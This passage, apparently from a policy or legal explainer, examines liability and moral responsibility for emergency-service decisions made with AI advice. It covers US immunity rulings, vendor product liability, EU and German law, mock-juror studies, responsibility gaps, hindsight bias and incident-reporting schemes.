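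The decision support system is a web-based tool that helps officials choose how to respond to a fire and document their reasons. The park never used it. Some park leaders had skipped a required course and wrongly believed that the system was only for the most complex fires. Judge Boggs, who wrote the lead opinion, accepted that using the system was mandatory but treated its use as part of deciding how to fight the fire. Judge Gilman dissented on this point, arguing that officials had to use the system, though they could choose how, and that a lack of training did not justify immunity.

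Gilman's argument is hard to answer, because the command structure also exists to help people decide how to fight fires. Judge Nalbandian agreed that the two rules belonged together but would have protected the government on both. So two of the three judges, all but Boggs, rejected the distinction that decided the case. Another court could easily rule differently on a mandatory AI tool.

The notification rule is more useful to anyone drafting a protocol. The Sixth Circuit's *Abbott v. United States* (2023), about the same fire, had sent similar claims back to the trial court. Officials would be immune if they had assessed the danger to neighbours and found none, even if they were wrong, but not if they had never assessed it. WVLT (2026) reported that the trial judge dismissed 11 of the cases on 31 March 2026 after finding that the park had made its assessments and that its decisions about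 warnings were "far from perfect" but protected. The plaintiffs filed a notice of appeal in April, according to Hoodline's *Gatlinburg Fire Families Take Fight Back to Court After Case Toss* (2026).

For Millbrook, the effect would depend on a few words.

| Wording of the protocol | Likely effect in a federal case |
|---|---|
| "The commander should consider the forecast." | The decision stays protected. |
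| "The commander must review the forecast before deciding." | A commander who skips the review may lose the protection. The decision after a review stays protected. |
| "At 40% or more, the commander must order an evacuation." | A commander who overrides the tool loses the protection. |

The model evacuation protocol described earlier leaves the main decision to the commander, who can accept, change or reject the tool's suggestion. It also imposes firm duties, including phoning the neighbouring county and declaring the tool out of service when its data are more than 30 minutes old. Staff who neglected those duties would be more exposed to liability than a commander who reviewed everything but chose badly.

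It is better for an agency to write "must" only for steps that staff can carry out even on the worst night of the year than to write "should" throughout. Firm duties exist to stop people from forgetting things. They can lead to a loss of immunity, but the claimant still has to prove carelessness and causation to win the case.

These rulings concern the federal government, and state law may differ. In California, a mandatory duty has to come from an enactment such as a statute, regulation or ordinance. A county's internal manual would not normally create one, though it could help show what reasonable care required.

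### Suing the vendor

California's immunity for rescue services covers public bodies and rescue personnel, but not software companies. Vendors elsewhere are also unlikely to share a county's immunity, so the vendor might be the only defendant left for the driver's family in the third case.

American product liability law makes sellers pay for injuries that defective products cause. A product can be defective because of its design, a manufacturing error or a missing warning. The driver's family might argue that a safer design would have displayed the age of the wind data, or that the vendor should have warned buyers that the model ignores embers. If residents died because a commander overrode sound advice, their families would have a much weaker claim, since the tool worked. They could still argue that it had raised so many false alarms that nobody believed it.

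Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In the 1980s, federal appeals courts treated faulty aeronautical charts as defective products and held their publishers liable. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit refused to do the same for a mushroom guide whose readers had eaten poisonous species, reasoning that a book conveys ideas, while a chart is a technical tool more like a compass. A fire-spread map that commanders use to choose roads seems closer to the chart.

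Lawsuits over chatbots may be the first to settle how far negligence and product liability extend to AI developers, a question that the law firm WSHB says courts are only now being asked to decide. O'Brien (2026) reported that a father had sued Google for wrongful death and product liability, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had fed his son's delusions before the son's suicide.

A vendor's most obvious defence is that the software only advised and a human decided, as Corti told Beekman about its work in Seattle. This defence is strong if the commander had time to check the advice and reasons to doubt it. It is weaker if the commander had only ten seconds, because a vendor that sells a recommendation tool can hardly argue that people following its recommendations was unforeseeable.

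Vendors' contracts often exclude any guarantee that the output is accurate and cap what the vendor owes the buyer, for example at one year's fees. Seattle pays Corti about $260,000 a year. If a city with a contract of that size and such a cap lost a $5 million lawsuit because of a software fault, it would have to pay at least $4.74 million itself. These terms bind the city, but the injured person never signed them and can still sue the vendor.

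An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. An agency should ask the vendor for one that covers defects and is exempt from the liability cap. Some vendors instead ask the agency to indemnify them if a resident sues. Agreeing to that could give away much of the benefit of the agency's immunity. The agency should also require the vendor to carry insurance, because an indemnity is useful only if the vendor can pay.

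**Sharing the damages.** Jurors often have to divide the fault in percentages. Suppose they value the driver's death at $1 million and assign 60% of the fault to the county, 30% to the vendor and 10% to the driver, who stopped to film the fire. If the county is immune, the family's compensation depends on state law. Under joint and several liability, one defendant can owe the whole sum minus the victim's share, so the vendor could owe $900,000. Where each defendant owes only its own share, the vendor pays $300,000 and nobody pays the county's $600,000. In the few states that still apply contributory negligence, the driver's 10% would leave the family with nothing.

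Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. They also describe a 2026 Colorado law that divides liability between developers and deployers by relative fault, but it applies only to certain discrimination cases and so would not cover a Millbrook claim.

### The European Union's new product rules

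From 9 December 2026, EU member states must apply the revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. It settles the question that remains open in America, because it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for a defect even if it took every reasonable care. Claimants have to prove the defect, their damage and the link between the two, but the directive makes the defect and the link easier to prove:

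- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's requirements could count here once they apply.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

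Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property, including homes, but not property used only for business. The manufacturer cannot avoid liability to an injured person through a contract term, even one the agency has agreed to. It also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce. An agency that substantially modifies a tool, perhaps by retraining it on data from local fires, can become liable as a manufacturer.

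If Millbrook were in the EU, the driver's family would therefore have a much better chance against the vendor. The vendor might reply that a wrong forecast is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The family could answer that the defective product was the software that made the forecast. This seems the better reading, but no court has ruled on it. The vendor can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has excluded that defence.

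The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which was not written with software in mind. Residents whose agency installed its tool in 2025 may therefore have weaker rights than residents of a neighbouring district that waited until 2027.

### How Germany treats the state

The directive doesn't change each country's rules on government liability. In Germany, section 839 of the Civil Code makes officials liable if they culpably breach a duty owed to the injured person. Article 34 of the constitution then transfers that liability to the public body. The body can recover the money from the official only if the official acted intentionally or with gross negligence, so a German commander has about as much protection from personal liability as an American one.

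The public body's position is very different because Germany has no general immunity for discretionary decisions. A court will not replace the official's judgment with its own, but it will examine whether the official used that judgment lawfully. A commander who overrode sound advice after weighing the forecast against field reports would probably have acted lawfully. One who never looked at the forecast might have acted unlawfully. So might one who followed it automatically, because failing to exercise discretion is itself an error.

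If the official was merely negligent, section 839 makes the state liable only when the claimant cannot obtain compensation elsewhere. Courts have narrowed this rule, but a German authority could still argue that the driver's family must first seek compensation from the vendor. The new directive may strengthen that argument by making vendors easier to sue.

Causation is often the main obstacle in Germany too. After more than 130 people died in the Ahr valley flood of July 2021, prosecutors investigated the district's former head. They closed the criminal investigation in 2024, partly because they could not establish that earlier warnings would have saved lives. Criminal cases need stronger proof than civil ones, where a gross breach of duty can also shift the burden of proof to the defendant. In 2017, after a girl nearly drowned at a supervised public bathing place, the Federal Court of Justice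 held that those responsible for supervision would have to prove that a grossly negligent breach had not caused her injuries. A court might apply the same reasoning to an authority that ignored an evacuation alert for hours.

### What mock jurors think of people who reject AI advice

If a case reaches a jury, the jurors must decide whether following or rejecting the tool was reasonable. Researchers have tested how jurors judge this for doctors but not for emergency responders.

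Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults an account of a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and harmed the patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The patient had ovarian cancer, and the doctor gave either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

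| Treatment given and AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, AI agreed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, AI disagreed | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

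Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability need not discourage doctors from accepting AI advice. Their average ratings, arranged here by treatment, show how much more reasonable a doctor's decision seemed when the AI supported it. Among Americans, the AI's support added 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor chose, somewhat more than the 0.29 points added by giving standard care. German physicians gave the AI's support the most weight when the dose was non-standard. Every average is above 4, the middle of the scale, so even a doctor who departed from both standard care and the AI's advice seemed more reasonable than not.

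The effect looks larger in radiology. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 participants judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. According to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software, 72.9% held the radiologist liable when the AI had caught the brain bleed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the chest case, a lung cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%.

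Telling participants that half of the AI's alerts were false reduced the figure from 72.9% to 48.8%. Knowing the false-alert rate might also help a dispatcher in Copenhagen, where more than four in five alerts were false.

How a person works with the tool can also affect liability. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, whose abstract appears on Sciety, reports on 282 participants who judged another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. They sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice rather than once, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). A commander who records an assessment of the fire before opening the tool's map, then reassesses it afterwards, might likewise be less likely to be found liable.

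Nguyen and colleagues studied how jurors reassign fault when they want to blame an AI, which no court can hold liable. Their 199 American participants each judged two incidents involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and a loss of data. At first, 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI. When they learned that they could not, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or to the person using the AI in 27% to 73% of those cases, depending on how the researchers calculated it. In Millbrook, the fault might move to the commander or to a resident who was slow to leave. The experiment treated the AI's developer and deployer as one party, so it cannot show how jurors would divide fault between a vendor and a county.

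These results apply only partly to emergency response. The participants read short summaries and decided without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors. Doctors have an agreed standard of care for many illnesses, but commanders have nothing as precise for evacuations, so jurors might rely more on the tool's advice when judging a commander. They might also be more forgiving of someone who had four minutes to decide. Where liability requires gross negligence, jurors would have to find conduct far worse than the lapses in these experiments.

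Many claims would never reach a jury, because a judge usually decides whether an agency is immune, and judges alone try claims under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The finding about false alerts probably transfers best to emergency response, because it depends on the tool's record, not on anything medical. A county can use that record in its defence only if it measured the tool's error rate before the fire.

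## How should responsibility be judged and errors investigated after a crisis?

Blaming someone for a decision made with AI advice is fair only if they could understand the advice, had time to check it and were free to reject it. A dispatcher with seconds to act often cannot meet all three conditions, but a mayor with hours usually does, or could have by asking questions. American law often leaves nobody liable, so employers, inquiries and the public judge many of these decisions. They can also consider matters a court might never reach, such as who set the alert threshold.

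Two invented cases help compare the main theories. In one, a dispatcher has ten seconds to accept or reject a cardiac arrest alert, rejects it, and the patient dies. In the other, a forecasting tool gives a river town a 30% chance of flooding by morning. The mayor, who can order an evacuation, considers the forecast for six hours and decides not to. The town floods and four people drown.

### The official who decides

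On one view, whoever makes the decision is fully responsible for it, whatever the software recommended. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes a philosophical basis for this view, that algorithms remain human tools however complex or autonomous they become. American aviation law takes a similar position. According to Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it even though autopilots now do much of the flying.

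The view has practical advantages. Everybody knows whom to ask for an explanation, and an official who can't blame the computer has a reason to check it. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) also proves mathematically that, if everyone has perfect information, only an "elected dictatorship", in which the group in effect picks one member to decide, can ensure that some individual is responsible for every outcome. Because nobody has perfect information in a disaster, the proof is a weak reason for concentrating authority in an American incident commander rather than a British coordinating group.

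Holding the mayor fully responsible is fairly reasonable, because the mayor sought the power to make such decisions and had time to phone the weather service for a second opinion. The dispatcher had ten seconds and probably no say in choosing the tool, setting its threshold or writing the script. The dispatcher had a formal right to say no, but it gave them very little control over how the call was likely to end.

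### Everyone who shaped the decision

A rival view holds that responsibility is shared among the people who chose, configured, bought and used the tool. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) argues that the nearest operator is often not the most culpable person when an AI system contributes to an accident. In the dispatcher's case, a physician may have approved an alert threshold that made four in five alerts false, and a manager may have cancelled the training. In the mayor's case, an adviser may have passed on the 30% without explaining what it meant.

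When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that it is older than AI, because large bureaucracies and companies have always had it. But one person's responsibility doesn't have to reduce another's. If a mechanic skips a brake check and the driver speeds, both may be seriously to blame. An inquiry can avoid much of the problem by asking what each person should have done differently, instead of dividing up a fixed amount of blame.

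The public may already hold officials responsible for decisions that follow an algorithm's advice. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans about a judge who released a drunk driver who then killed a pedestrian. When an algorithm had recommended release, people blamed the algorithm too, but they did not blame the judge any less. Compared with a judge who had no advice, they blamed the judge about 9% more for following a recommendation of release and about 6% more for overruling a recommendation of prison. Both increases were small and disappeared in a later sample. An elected mayor probably resembles the judge more than the doctors in the mock-juror studies, whose decisions seemed more reasonable to jurors when an AI agreed with them.

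### When nobody seems to be at fault

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they can predict and control, and nobody can fully predict or control a machine that keeps changing its behaviour. Society would then have to give up either such machines or the hope of holding someone responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call those who accept this argument "fatalists". According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), their opponents, the "deflationists", believe that existing institutions can cope.

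Some philosophers, including Peter Königs in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), accept that responsibility gaps exist but doubt that they matter. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci make the dispute easier to apply by separating four gaps. The examples here are invented.

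| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A well-tested tool fails on a kind of call that nobody could have anticipated |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions | A dispatcher cannot say why one patient waited, because the score came without reasons |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain itself to citizens | A city does not know how its vendor's prompts work |
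| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job | Buyers expect dispatchers to catch errors, and dispatchers assume the buyers tested the tool |

In many cases where nobody seems to be at fault, an investigation would probably find that somebody skipped a test or ignored a complaint. In others, there may be nobody to blame. A patient could die even though the vendor and the dispatch centre tested the tool properly and the dispatcher followed a sound protocol. The agency would still have to explain the death and fix the tool, because those duties don't depend on anyone being at fault.

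Politicians often say "I take responsibility" after a disaster. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether such a declaration can fill a responsibility gap. A mayor can promise to explain what happened and put it right. But the promise can't make a careful decision careless, and it is no reason to stop asking who else made mistakes.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled goes wrong. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology rather than the nearest operator.

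One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank that operators used to estimate it stayed full. The operators concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, though managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running.

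Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it set the warning off again. Elish argues that because the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, only the pilots could be judged to have failed.

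A dispatch service can put its staff in the same position by making them responsible for the final decision but giving them only ten seconds to make it and no reasons for the AI tool's recommendation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a similar example from medicine, in which a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and the nurse assigned to check it takes the blame.

There are good objections to relying too heavily on the idea of moral crumple zones. Elish accepts that the operators in these accidents made serious mistakes, and *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) describes people in moral crumple zones as "potentially blameworthy". The concept is a reminder that blame may be misplaced, but it gives no way to work out how much the operator still deserves. It also doesn't fit every accident. After the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame in the press and in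 lawsuits fell on the manufacturer. Elish notes that those accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiries, and that the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault. A sudden, heavily reported disaster in which an official had some of the relevant information is more likely to produce a crumple zone.

Experiments on blame have also produced conflicting results. In four studies of bank lending mistakes, reported by Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants assigned 7 to 14 more points of responsibility, out of 100, to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another person, even when they imagined being that human. But in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants rated an AI system better able to foresee a harm than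 its user, by 67.9 points to 38.1. The user in that experiment had done nothing wrong, which may explain the difference. Earlier research described in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) found that people tend to blame a bad outcome on a single party, but not consistently on the human or the AI. An inquiry therefore shouldn't assume either that the dispatcher is at fault or that the dispatcher is a scapegoat.

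### What a person needs before blame is fair

A person is normally morally responsible for a harm only if they contributed to it and understood the situation well enough, as Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't blame me*. For emergency decisions, it helps to ask separately what the person knew, how much time they had and whether they had the power to refuse.

| | Dispatcher with ten seconds | Mayor with six hours |
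|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Training in what the tool misses; a screen that shows whether it is working | The forecast's past errors and the likely cost of each mistake |
| Time | Enough to ask the question in the protocol | Enough to get a second forecast and hear from people at the river |
| Power to refuse | A quick override, with no penalty for using it | Legal authority, buses and shelters |
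| Blame would be fair if | The dispatcher muted the alerts or skipped the question for no reason | The mayor never read the forecast or never asked what 30% meant |

A missing condition excuses only someone who didn't cause it to be missing. A dispatcher whose employer offered no training has an excuse, but a mayor who skipped the briefing to attend a dinner does not.

The power to refuse is the easiest of the three to fake. Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten critical situations, participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject all those offered. The software offered some participants all six possible actions and others only four, two or one. After a crash, people offered one action felt less responsible than the rest, but those offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six. A dispatcher with "accept" and "reject"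 buttons may therefore feel responsible for a death even if they had no good basis for choosing between them.

People made better decisions only when the software limited them to a single option, which was correct in every situation but the last. So the setup that prevented the most crashes also left the human overseer with the least to be responsible for. Faas and colleagues question whether the law should require human oversight in such cases.

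TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* describes an experiment in which managers paid smaller bonuses to people who didn't follow an AI's advice, even when ignoring it led to a better decision. An agency that penalizes dispatchers even for correct overrides can't fairly blame them for following a bad alert.

By these standards, the dispatcher acted reasonably if the caller, when asked, said the patient was breathing normally. The mayor has more to explain. Under the threshold formula for alerts, a 30% chance of flooding justifies evacuation if staying put in a flood would be more than 2.3 times as bad as evacuating for nothing. It probably would be, because lives were at risk. The mayor might still have had a good reason, such as hospital patients who could not safely travel at night.

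### Reconstructing the decision

After-action reviews usually begin with radio logs and interviews. An inquiry into an AI-assisted decision must also establish what the software did, but the vendor may replace the model within weeks.

1. **Preserve the evidence on the first day.** The tool's log should already hold the model version, the output, the screen as the user saw it and the reason for any override. Investigators also need the full input and any phone messages, which the Eaton fire reviewers at first lacked.
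2. **Interview people before showing them the logs.** Once a dispatcher has read that the alert appeared at 2:14:07, it is hard to separate what they remember from what they have read.
3. **Run the saved input through the saved version.** A language model may answer differently each time, so investigators might run it 100 times and count how often it gives the harmful advice. They can then change one input, such as the age of the wind data, to look for the cause.
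4. **Judge the decision from a file that stops when the person decided.** Anything learned later goes in a separate file.
5. **Compare it with similar cases,** including those that ended well.

Rerunning the model helps investigators even if nobody can explain how it works. *A Review of Ethical Challenges in AI for Emergency Management* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of explaining AI models as one reason it is hard to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

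Comparing a dispatcher's decision with similar decisions in the logs can change the verdict. Suppose the logs contain 200 alerts that dispatchers rejected after a caller reported normal breathing, and four of those patients were in cardiac arrest. Rejecting such alerts was right 98% of the time, and the 2% risk is below the 3% to 5% at which Copenhagen's figures would justify acting. The dispatcher made the same choice as everyone else, and the service should look for a better question to ask callers. If the logs show instead that this dispatcher rejected 60 alerts without asking anything, while colleagues did so about five times each, the problem is probably the dispatcher.

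Investigators can also give the file to ten experienced dispatchers who don't know how the call ended. Safety specialists call this a substitution test. If seven of the ten would have rejected the alert, disciplining one person would be unfair and would do little to protect the next caller.

### How knowing the outcome distorts judgment

Step 4 is harder than it sounds because of hindsight bias: people who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this bias with a decision much like the mayor's. They asked 76 Stanford students whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge through the winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to block the river. The watch would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the students were to approve the watch only if the annual chance of a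 flood was above 10%.

Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before anything had happened, and 6 of 25 (24%) wanted to hire the operator. The others heard nearly identical evidence as jurors, after the city had decided against hiring and a flood had damaged a bakery, and 29 of 51 (57%) held the city responsible. Most jurors therefore faulted the city for a choice that about three-quarters of the planners had also made. The sample was small, so the true difference between the groups could be from about 11 to 54 percentage points, and a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame.

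Warning jurors about hindsight did not help. The judge cautioned about half of them and asked them to imagine other outcomes, and 56% of this group held the city responsible, compared with 58% of the rest. An inquiry needs to do more than remind its members to be fair, which is why the substitution test hides the outcome.

Outcome bias is a related error in which people rate the same decision as worse because it turned out badly. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) had 692 people judge medical decisions and found a large effect, with ratings differing by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations depending on the result. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64. In *Ain’t blaming you*, Ismagilova and Ploner (2025) found the bias both when an agent made a financial decision and when the agent delegated it to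 an algorithm.

But an inquiry shouldn't ignore outcomes altogether. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, argues that courts have failed to consider systematically what an outcome can reveal about the quality of a decision. Suppose a tool gave a town a 5% chance of flooding. Before the flood, an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that this figure is sound and a 20% chance that a careful analysis would have given 50%. After the flood, the expert should put the probability that the forecast was unsound at 0.20 × 0.50 ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05), or about 71%. The flood is therefore a strong reason to investigate the forecast, but it doesn't show that the mayor, who saw only the 5% figure, should have known better.

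### Reporting without blame, discipline and public inquiry

The best-known model of blame-free reporting is in American aviation. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, controllers and others, and it removes their names. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents are excluded.

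Dispatch centres could gain much from a similar scheme. A dispatcher who nearly accepted a dangerous recommendation may be the only person who knows, and won't mention it if the likely result is a reprimand. Near misses are also far more common than deaths, so a centre can learn from them sooner. The weakness is that people choose what to report. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends combining mandatory reports with other channels. CSET found that voluntary reporting in American health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare.

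Discipline is appropriate for conduct that colleagues would recognise as reckless or dishonest, such as muting every alert or altering a log. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that if people can routinely escape blame for wrongdoing, they have less incentive to be careful. Families may also find it intolerable if nobody faces consequences. But managers may punish an ordinary mistake because the result was terrible, and staff may then hide the next one. Many safety specialists favour a "just culture", which means supporting people who make honest errors, coaching those who take unwise short cuts and punishing recklessness.

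A public inquiry can look beyond staff to the people who bought the tool and the officials who funded it. It may also have the power to compel a vendor to give evidence. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in 2017, shows the value of this broader scope, although AI played no part. Until 2:47 a.m., firefighters and control-room staff followed standard procedure and told residents to stay in their flats. The inquiry concluded that commanders should have ordered an evacuation between 1:30 and 1:50, but also that the fire brigade had not trained them to recognise when one was necessary. Its final report took seven years, which is too long to wait to correct software that is still being used for emergency calls.

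An agency can use all three if it keeps them separate. Staff will not speak freely to a safety investigator who also decides whether to dismiss them. For a similar reason, US federal law bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board accident reports in lawsuits for damages. Confidential reporting suits near misses, but a disaster calls for a public inquiry by an outside body if it killed many people or if the agency would otherwise be investigating itself.

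### Telling the people who were harmed

A patient harmed by an AI-assisted decision may never learn that software was involved. For example, someone whose ambulance came late cannot see the software score that caused the delay.

England's statutory duty of candour is a useful rule for such cases. Since 2014, it has required health service organisations, including ambulance trusts, to tell patients or their families about serious safety incidents as soon as reasonably practicable. They must give a truthful account of the known facts, apologise, explain what further inquiries they will make and follow up in writing. The duty does not mention AI, but an account that left out a misleading alert would be incomplete. American 911 centres have no equivalent national duty. Many states stop claimants from using a health worker's apology as evidence, though some of those laws protect only expressions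 of sympathy, not admissions of fault.

A good disclosure would tell the family what the tool showed, what the dispatcher did and what nobody yet knows. "A computer error delayed the ambulance" is a poor explanation, because people chose the computer's settings. If sending the ambulance 20 seconds earlier would probably not have saved the patient, the agency should tell the family that too, preferably through a clinician.

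The duty to disclose errors is harder to meet when an audit finds ones that nobody had noticed. If a review shows that a tool missed cardiac arrests among callers with a particular accent, the agency will have to trace those patients, and some families will learn years later that help might have come sooner. Contacting them will be painful and may lead to lawsuits, but otherwise the agency would know more about a death than the family does.

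### Who collects AI incidents in emergency services?

No national body appears to record AI incidents in emergency services as a separate category. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned in 2024 that the government had no central, up-to-date picture of certain AI incidents. It recommended starting with a system for reporting incidents in public services.

In the United States, systems for reporting AI incidents are mostly still proposals. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a confidential national reporting hub, probably run by the standards agency NIST and modelled partly on the aviation regulator's system. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, lists a mandatory federal repository and an anonymous channel for whistleblowers as possible improvements. *Designing Incident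 Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries that could inform the design of one for AI.

Private and international databases record some cases, often from news reports, so they tend to omit cases that journalists don't report. They can also be wrong, as the OECD's entry on Seattle was.

The European Union's reporting duty for providers, due in December 2027, will come closest to a national system, but it will cover only high-risk tools. Providers can also report only the incidents they learn about, and they may not learn of one unless the dispatch centre has traced the patient. Existing schemes could fill some of the gap more cheaply. American firefighters, for example, have had a voluntary near-miss reporting system since 2005, and a form like theirs needs only one more question, on whether software had advised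 anyone involved.
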